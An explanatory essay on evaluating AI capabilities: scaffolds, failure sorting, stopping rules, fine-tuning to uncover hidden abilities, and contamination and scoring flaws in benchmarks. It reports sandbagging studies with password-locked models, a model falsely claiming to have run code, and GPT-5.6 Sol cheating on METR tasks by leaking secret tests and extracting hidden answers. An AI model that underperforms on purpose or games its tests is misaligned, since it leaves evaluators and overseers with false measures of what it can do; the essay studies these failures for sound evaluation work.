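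Tasks can also leak through the scaffold if its builders used them while improving it. When METR measured the effect of its own scaffolding, it used a fresh set of tasks instead of the suite its engineers had been working with. An outside body can also keep the test data as a precaution. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, the US standards agency NIST planned to begin such a programme in summer 2026. It would test volunteers' models on sequestered data, starting with image analysis.

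### A baseline, then the transcripts

The evaluator next runs the model in a plain configuration to get a baseline for later results. UK AISI asks for this baseline and a small pilot study. The exploratory tasks also help catch a faulty copy of the model, since companies that serve a model sometimes compress its parameters or set it up wrongly. NAAIMES advises checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores.

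Suppose the baseline is 22%. The evaluator can't tell from that number what to fix, so she reads the *transcripts*, the full records of what the model wrote and what the tools returned. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI researchers argue that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

METR's 2026 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code include good examples of different problems that would look much the same in a table of scores. In one run, the model made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, the model could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, it used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so those queries gave it no information.

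METR also had a language model scan every run for cheating, and a person checked the runs it flagged. The 2024 guidelines relied more on people reading the runs. UK AISI published a separate account of its transcript analysis in October 2025, three months after the protocol.

### Sorting the failures

METR classifies failures by how easily further work would remove them. A failure's type determines how the evaluator may handle it during development and in the final test.

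| Type | Example | During development | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve it without fitting the fix to these tasks, or decide to correct each case | Leave it, unless she decided to correct each case |
| "Real" | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Leave it |

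A spurious failure can be fixed in a way that works on practically any set of tasks. When the model's habits cause the failure, METR expects that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake. The mistake should also recur in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a sentence in the prompt may correct the habit. If it underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates that of others, METR treats the problem as real.

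METR calls a failure "real" if nobody sees an obvious fix. The name is a little misleading, since a much better scaffold might prevent some of these failures. Tradeoffs are the hardest to classify. The four-step plan looks like a tradeoff, because telling the model to reconsider its plans might also make it abandon good ones.

METR has not shown experimentally that failures fall into these groups. It warns that the result will be too high if evaluators call real failures spurious, and too low if they call spurious failures real. A sensible check is to have two people sort the same transcripts separately and report how often they agree.

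### Choosing a technique

The evaluator can also use the transcripts to decide what to try. If the model misunderstands what kind of answer the evaluator wants, adding *worked examples* to the prompt is an easy fix. The model continues the pattern in the examples, and its parameters don't change. Examples help most when a task has an unusual format or an unwritten convention. They can also do harm, because the model may copy an accidental feature, such as the length of the sample answers.

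*Step-by-step reasoning* helps when each stage of a problem depends on the one before, as in the puzzle of the ball and the cups. It helps little with recalling a fact, which the model either knows or doesn't. Some models reason this way without being prompted, so the evaluator mostly adjusts their reasoning setting.

Failed tool calls, or a model that ignores a good tool, suggest a problem with the *tool descriptions*, the passages in the prompt that give each tool's name, input format and output. These passages are the model's only information about a tool the evaluator has built, so one wrong detail about the syntax can spoil every run. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contestant in a 2025 hacking competition for AI agents who spent 17 hours on an agent and repeatedly revised its prompts. Most of the changes recommended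 tools that the model could use more easily, made it inspect a task before choosing a strategy, or stopped it from guessing the answer.

*Repeated sampling with selection* is useful when the model sometimes succeeds and the evaluator has a way to recognise success, like the automatic checker in the earlier case of one success in 1,000 outputs. Selection is easy on the practice servers, because the secret file either opens or it doesn't. Without a checker, the evaluator can take the most common answer, but voting amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. On a question with two possible answers, if attempts are independent, a majority vote of 11 raises a success rate of 60% to 75% and lowers one of 40% to 25%. NAAIMES asks evaluators to state which rule they used, since "at least one success in ten" and "the average over ten" measure different things.

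*Splitting a task among agents* works well when the parts are largely independent, such as searching five programs for flaws. It works much less well for a long chain of dependent steps, because every handover can lose a detail that matters later. UK AISI's list of techniques also includes having several copies of a model criticise each other's work, which can help if the model is better at finding mistakes than at avoiding them.

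In *automated prompt search*, a program writes variants of the prompt, scores them on the development set and builds on the best. The same idea works for whole scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model inspects the tasks, writes a scaffold for a weaker one such as GPT-5.4-mini, and revises it according to its score on a validation set, before a final measurement on test tasks. The method needs automatic scoring and cheap runs. It also makes the selection problem worse, because a program can try hundreds of variants. *AI4AI at Test-Time* counts how often the stronger model uses the validation set as a measure of efficiency, and this count would also help a reader judge how much chance might have inflated the validation score.

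### One change at a time

If the evaluator adds worked examples, rewrites the tool descriptions and doubles the token budget all at once, and the score rises, she can't tell which change helped. As with the model and the scaffold, she has to change one thing at a time. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), for example, researchers varied how abstractly they described a procedure to an agent and whether they included a worked example, while keeping the tasks, model settings, scaffold and grading fixed.

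Reliable comparisons need many tasks. With separate runs of 50 tasks each, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about ten points, as large as the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 385 tasks for each configuration. Running both configurations on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually reduces this number.

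Testing one change at a time can also miss changes that only help together. A longer token budget may be useless until the model has a better way to store its notes. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that combining techniques tended to bring out hidden abilities better, although some appeared only after fine-tuning. It seems best to test single changes first to find what causes a failure, then test a few combinations of the changes that helped.

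NAAIMES asks for a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect, and UK AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. Without the failed attempts, a reader cannot tell how many prompts the evaluators tried before finding the best one.

### Stopping by a rule set in advance

An evaluator who stops when the score looks about right will tend to confirm what she expected. A developer hoping for a low score on a dangerous ability also has a reason to stop early. METR's stopping rule is therefore based on failures instead of the score. The evaluator continues until she has dealt with every spurious failure. She must also have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the five most important causes and found that new types keep appearing.

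The second option prevents an endless search, but the choice of five is a convention. An evaluator could also satisfy the rule by defining causes narrowly, so the rule works better if she fixes the categories before development begins. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance. NAAIMES describes a strict version in which evaluators write and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start working with the model.

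A small study of software requirements shows that the rule for when to stop refining prompts should fit the evaluation's purpose. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), researchers refined their prompts on material kept out of the final evaluation and then froze them, as they should. They stopped refining when the prompts gave consistent outputs from both models being tested. That rule was reasonable for their aim of comparing the two models under simple prompts, but it would be a poor one for finding out the most that either model can do.

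### The test run

The evaluator now freezes the configuration and runs the 50 held-out tasks. If she sees the score, returns to development and tests again, the 50 tasks have become development tasks and she needs new held-out tasks.

METR's procedure does not quite meet this standard, because it lets the evaluator fix spurious failures during the test. Say the model solves 24 of the 50 tasks, or 48%, and six of the failures are spurious. METR allows her to repair the fault and rerun those six, to correct the mistake and continue from that point, or to count the runs as successes. If she reruns the six and three succeed, the score rises to 27, or 54%. If she counts all six as successes, it rises to 30, or 60%.

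The corrections raise the score because she applies them to failures but not to lucky successes. METR accepts this bias when testing for dangerous abilities, where an underestimate is the worse mistake, and treats a score that falls noticeably after such corrections as evidence of gaming. The 48% is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a product works. The evaluator can serve both readers by reporting the original score, the corrected score and the number of runs she changed. With only 50 tasks, either score has a sampling error of roughly 14 points in either direction.

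METR is stricter about successes that look undeserved. The evaluator may alter and rerun such a task only if there is a clear bug, or if a new trial with people shows that the task is much easier than the original trial suggested. Otherwise a developer could explain away unwelcome successes one by one.

Several patterns in the results should make the evaluator suspicious. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that she fitted the configuration to particular tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and scattered successes on very hard ones suggest that the system can pass them by guessing. Widely varying results on a single task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes.

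METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the result is plausible. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

### How much effort is enough?

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its procedure within a month, though it admitted that the work is labour-intensive. Whether a month is enough depends on the question. For a dangerous ability, the natural standard is to match the resources of the relevant actor, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, does. In the invented case, two weeks of work and $2,000 would be enough to test fairly what the criminal can do, but far too little to draw a conclusion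 about the foreign agency.

This standard is only as precise as its description of the actor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' policies and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. A promise to match "a capable adversary" would also be too vague, but specifying the adversary's hours, money and access would fix most of the problem. Even when the adversary is well described, some advantages are hard for evaluators to copy. There may be thousands of adversaries, and they can use prompts and scaffolds that other people publish after the evaluation ends, which is one reason to keep a safety margin.

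An equal elicitation budget makes more sense for comparing models. Suppose model A scores 60% after a week and 62% after a month, while model B scores 50% and 70% (invented figures). A customer who will spend a week on setup should choose A. A regulator concerned about an attacker who would spend a month should worry more about B, which a one-week comparison would rank lower.

An equal budget can mean the same configuration for every model or the same amount of work on each. These differ when a prompt suits one model better than another. NAAIMES recommends always marking answers in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. METR's recent measurements are a compromise. METR does not optimise its general scaffolds for any family of models, but it measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary results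 suggest that each model does better in the scaffold used for it. This takes less work than the 2024 guidelines, which asked for repeated rounds of fixing failures, and it suits a series in which METR compares many models over time.

Under either standard, the evaluator should record how the score rose with effort. If the last week of a month's work added eight points, she has no reason to think the search was nearly complete. If the score stayed flat that week, she has better evidence that it was, though she may only have run out of ideas. How well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question", as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* puts it.

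### Letting outsiders try

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, invited outsiders to do something similar in March 2025 by opening two hacking competitions to AI agents. The first offered $7,500 in prizes and had 20 tasks. Palisade had set their difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, should solve about half. The second had 62 tasks, and fewer AI teams took part. Petrov and Volkov report these results for the three agents that entered both:

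| Agent | First contest (20 tasks) | Second contest (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, from an outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |

In the first contest, three outside agents matched the 19, and the best AI team came 20th among 403 registered teams. In the second, CAI came 859th of 8,129. Palisade's agents did badly there because about two thirds of the tasks required contact with other machines, which its scaffold could not handle well. An evaluator relying on those agents would have seen at most five successes, while an outsider found 20.

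The results show that Palisade's original agent fell short, but Palisade could have found that out without the contest, since an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests also solved 19 of the first 20 tasks. Effort did not predict success very well. CAI's builders spent about 500 hours on their agent, and the contestant who spent 17 hours solved just as many tasks. Entrants could build their agents as they liked, so some of the differences in results may come from the models rather than the elicitation.

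A contest with poor results would be much harder to interpret, because the best teams may have stayed away. Palisade invited nine companies that specialise in AI hacking tools to the first contest, and none accepted.

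## What does further training reveal that prompting does not?

Better prompts, scaffolds and voting rules don't change a model's parameters. An evaluator can design them well and still miss an ability that the parameters support.

Refusals are the easiest cause to see. Bad habits are harder to notice because the model still answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An unfamiliar answer format can also make a model perform below its ability.

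Another possible cause is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model might give wrong answers on purpose if it recognised a test of dangerous abilities and reasoned that a high score would bring restrictions. Low scores can also arise without any plan by the model. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and that a dishonest developer could hide one deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the dishonest developer to Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' emissions.

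Trying more prompts may not help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though of a behaviour rather than an ability. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. The paper's own test prompts did not trigger this behaviour, and only a large automated search had found prompts that did.

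### Demonstrations and rewards

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the evaluator collects demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. Producing good answers is easy for school mathematics but perhaps impossible for open-ended research, or for a task that the model does better than any available person. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations written by a different model may disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think.

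*Reinforcement learning* needs tasks and a reliable way to score attempts, but no example answers. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well. This only works if some attempts succeed. In one version that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model attempts 640 problems once each, trains on the best 64 answers, and repeats. A model that succeeds 5% of the time produces about 32 correct answers, so about half of its training examples are right. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will more often than not produce no correct answers in a round, and it then trains on 64 wrong ones.

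Both methods require changing the model's parameters, so the evaluator needs either a copy of them or access to a fine-tuning service that the developer runs.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows how much ability the model has. To get around this, Greenblatt and colleagues made *password-locked models*. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well on a task when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password is then the target for any method that tries to elicit the ability without it.

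On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice benchmark MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. On a fourth task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, training on demonstrations never reached the target.

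The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers ended up better than that model but below the target, however many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew about Claude 3 after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude and testing it for dangerous abilities.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model's visible performance was very poor, because there were too few successes to reinforce.

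*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations, using models of the same type. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* by Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026). A model might resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out an ability, so a score that stays flat during this training is weaker evidence than it looks that the model lacks the ability.

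All these results come from habits that researchers planted, and an ability hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues were able to unlock very small models that had been locked from the start of their training, but this took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

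The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the problem harder by not telling the evaluators which models were sandbagging (performing below their ability). In the main game that Taylor and colleagues describe, a red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged unless a password was present, Cedar on most tasks and Oak only on computer security puzzles. The other three did not sandbag. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

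The blue team first had 160 person-hours in which it was not allowed to do any training. It judged one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. Prompting results caused most of these errors. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and Cedar gained less from prompting than one of the honest models did.

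The team then had 80 person-hours to fine-tune the models. For each task, it trained repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. On the tasks the team trained on, this brought out all of Cedar's hidden ability and raised its scores above those it got with the password. The team ran out of time before training any model on the security puzzles, so it missed Oak. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

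Even so, the team's final verdicts were right for only two of five models, partly because honest models improved too. One honest model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the team kept accusing it. A small model the team knew was honest gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks.

These gains are false alarms only if the aim is to catch sandbagging. For an evaluator measuring what a model can do, they show that the first test underestimated an honest model and that training has closed part of the elicitation gap. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it.

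Training the models not to refuse revealed no additional abilities here, and most scores fell. Earlier researchers had succeeded with this method, often by using training examples much closer to the test. The evidence for single demonstrations is also limited. Cedar and Oak both came from the same Llama model, every task had a clear right answer, and only one team played, whose two games, including an easier practice round, are too few to estimate an error rate.

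### Was the ability uncovered or taught?

If a fine-tuned model M′ scores higher than the original M, the training may have uncovered an ability M already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters when the people of concern can only write prompts, because somebody might stumble on a prompt that brings out a hidden ability but not one that M lacks.

The type of training doesn't settle the question, as Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Developers usually run reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Let p₀ be the original probability of an answer y to a prompt x, and R its reward. The ideal result of the training is then

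q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would then succeed about 96% of the time, while one that succeeded once in a billion would still almost always fail. A large jump in the score may therefore only mean that training made a rare success common. Supervised fine-tuning, however, can teach a model something new if the demonstrations come from a stronger source.

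Li and Liu propose checking whether the original model could already produce the behaviour within a finite budget, for example by sampling many times. This check is sensible but can mislead in the cases that matter most here. A password-locked model may fail thousands of times without its password, and the check would then count the hidden ability as one that training created.

Three simpler criteria are the number of training examples, the amount of computing relative to the original training (which Harding and Sharadin suggest), and whether tasks outside the training improve too. The right answer is more or less known in some of the experiments above. In the auditing game's tic-tac-toe task, most models won nearly every time after training on a single winning game. The opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves.

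| Case | Best explanation | Few examples? | Little computing? | Transfer to other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models on MMLU | Uncovered | No, a few hundred | Yes | Usually |
| Tic-tac-toe after one game | Mostly taught | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oak on the security puzzles | At least partly uncovered | Yes | Yes | No |

No column gets all three cases right. Counting examples fails in both directions. One reason a single example can achieve so much is that it may indicate which of the model's existing abilities is wanted. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with either "4" or "a simple addition problem".

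Transfer is the best of the three when it occurs. Some of the locked models had a separate password for each subject, and training on one subject usually restored ability in the others. Demonstrations in one subject are unlikely to have taught the content of another. A lack of transfer proves little, because a model can hide only one ability, as Oak did.

Donoway and colleagues suggest measuring how much information the model absorbs. Their *excess description length* adds up how badly the model predicts each training answer before it trains on that answer, then subtracts what the finished model would score on the same number of new questions:

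EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(answer i) − n · L

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss in bits. In an invented example, two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches that loss after ten questions and has absorbed 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily, averages 0.55 bits over the 1,000 questions, and has absorbed 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Although the two models have identical scores before and after training, the first probably had the ability already.

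*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits in one example can elicit much of a model's best performance when the ability was already there. There is still no agreed number of bits that separates eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one, and the measured number depends on the training procedure. Learning an unfamiliar answer format can also cause an initial spike in the measure, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

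A related approach restricts how much of the model may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap. Kane and colleagues compare training a small share of the available parameters with training all of them. With 5%, Qwen learned to claim that it had run code 64% as strongly as with full training. Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the automated search had never found in the model, were at 0%. When all the available parameters were trained, the difference disappeared. The method needs control models or control behaviours, and it deals with things that a model can certainly do but rarely does, so whether it would work for abilities is an open question.

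#### Oak's extra 22 points

Oak's result on the security puzzles is a borderline case. The password raised its score by 13 points, and training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. With 78 puzzles, that means Oak solved about 10 more with the password and about 27 more after the training. The red team had hidden Oak's ability to solve the first 10 or so, but it is unclear whether the other 17 were also hidden ability.

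Part of the gain may be luck, because the team trained for many passes and kept the version that scored best on the evaluation itself. That could account for several points, but hardly for 22. The password may also have restored only Oak's ordinary performance, which could fall short of its best for the same reasons as any honest model's. Finally, the demonstration came from a stronger model and may have shown Oak a new way of working.

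An evaluator could separate these explanations by taking Oak as it was before the training, giving it its password, and running it many times on the 17 extra puzzles. If it sometimes solved a puzzle, it could already solve that puzzle before the training. The evaluator could also train Oak on a transcript that uses the same tools for something unrelated to security. If most of the gain remained, Oak had mainly learned from the demonstration how to use the tools. Nobody has reported either experiment. But one transcript contains very little knowledge about 17 other puzzles, so most of the extra gain probably came from ability that Oak already had.

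### OpenAI's worst case

When a model's parameters are public, it matters much less whether further training uncovers an existing ability or teaches a new one, because a malicious user can do both. OpenAI took this view before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where it thought severe misuse was most plausible.

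The researchers imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to make a version that almost never refused. They then trained it further on tasks from each area, with a web browser and, for cybersecurity, a terminal.

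For an absolute standard, the researchers compared against OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level of risk in its safety policy. To see what the release would add to what was already public, they compared against open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen 3).

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. Some of the improvement came from ending refusals, a clear case of uncovering existing ability, and some came from added ability. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused, the extra training brought at most a slight gain, within the margin of error, and no version beat o3.

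Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of public models without substantially advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not fine-tune the competing open models, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, so their conclusion about added risk is fairly cautious on that point. The absolute comparison is less secure because it relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The training data were also small and the scaffolds simple, so a determined adversary might have got more out of the model. They also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

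## When does a success not show a capability?

Better scaffolds, larger budgets and further training help an evaluator avoid scoring a model too low, but a score can also be too high. Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence condition describes the general problem. Kevin, for example, sorted the vases correctly only because the forgeries happened to be the battered ones. An AI system's score can exceed its ability for at least six reasons, and evaluators can check for each.

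| Why the score is too high | Check |
|---|---|
| The model saw the answers in training | Use tasks written after its training ended, or ask it for details that the task doesn't give |
| The tasks contain a shortcut | Change them so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer |
| The model exploits the scorer | Read the successful runs, close the loophole and test again |
| The scaffold contains the solution | Run the same scaffold with a much weaker model |
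| A person helps during the run | Log every intervention and count unaided runs separately |
| The evaluator picks the best of many attempts with the answer key | Make the system choose one answer before anyone looks at the key |

Some of these checks give stronger evidence with one result than with the other. If a weak model scores well with the scaffold, the success probably comes from the scaffold. A low score is weaker evidence that the scaffold isn't responsible, because a weak model may be unable to use it at all.

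Shortcuts can come from how tasks are written. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends a broader precaution from psychology. Before testing reasoning, for example, researchers should specify which simple tasks and other abilities ought to go with it. A high score on number sequences alone would then be weak evidence of reasoning.

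Human help matters most in long tasks, where one remark can rescue a run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Counting the runs that a researcher rescued would raise these figures, but they would then measure the agent and the researcher together.

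### Answers that models had seen before

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. The risk is widespread, since 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to training-data contamination. Its 500 problems come from public code repositories. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original repairs are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data.

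OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 had the official fixes, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced material from some of the problems. Gemini, given only a problem's identifier and asked for its text and fix, supplied the fix's new rule for valid usernames. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

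A model that can recite a fix did not necessarily use it in the test. GPT-5.2's written reasoning is better evidence of such use. The tests for one problem required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 noted that this option might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, and decided to implement it. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI published examples of contaminated problems but no count, so it is unclear how much of any model's score comes from memory.

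### Tests that reject correct repairs

The same audit found errors in the other direction. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working repair that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one original repair fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

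On a benchmark of 500 problems, GPT-5.2's 31 surprising successes may have raised its score by up to 6.2 points. If those 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, the other 51 may have lowered its score by up to 10.2 points. The actual effects may be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, and it might have failed some of the 51 under fair tests too. The two errors partly cancel in the total, but by different amounts for models with different training data, so a lead of two or three points on this benchmark is very weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

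The audit was also more likely to find strict tests than lax ones, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed. Tests that accept wrong repairs would mostly be among the other 362 problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its method detected less contamination. The best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

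### How METR calculates a time horizon

Exploiting the scorer did the most visible damage to the time horizons that METR publishes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculate the horizon by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes skilled people, calculated as the geometric mean of the durations of their successful attempts. The agent's time horizon is h, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

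Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the horizon h. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore solve 80% of 24-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the model should solve about 20% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

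Even without cheating, a single time horizon is imprecise. METR (2026) puts the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Part of the error comes from the figures for how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if these figures were systematically off by as much as times vary between people, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

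Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

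The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed if it had not cheated |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The honest runs are typical of what the model can do |
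| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Passing by any route shows the ability |

Suppose the model attempts a long task six times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if runs with cheating are excluded and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six runs, the first rule gives 0% and the third gives 100%, while the second leaves no runs to score.

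Discarding the runs in which the model cheated follows Harding and Sharadin's advice to count only outputs directed at the task. It also shares their account's difficulty with a model that never tries. METR had no usable runs from GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. The estimate of 71 hours may also be biased, because if the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, the honest runs come disproportionately from tasks it could do.

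METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It could not say which assumption was right, and two of the estimates are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its suite unreliable. The suite has few tasks that long, so the curve reaches 50% well past most of the data. The amount of cheating may also depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the tasks, and every rule accounts only for cheating that METR caught. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

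METR relied on other evidence, benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable but less independent than a measurement would have been, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post.

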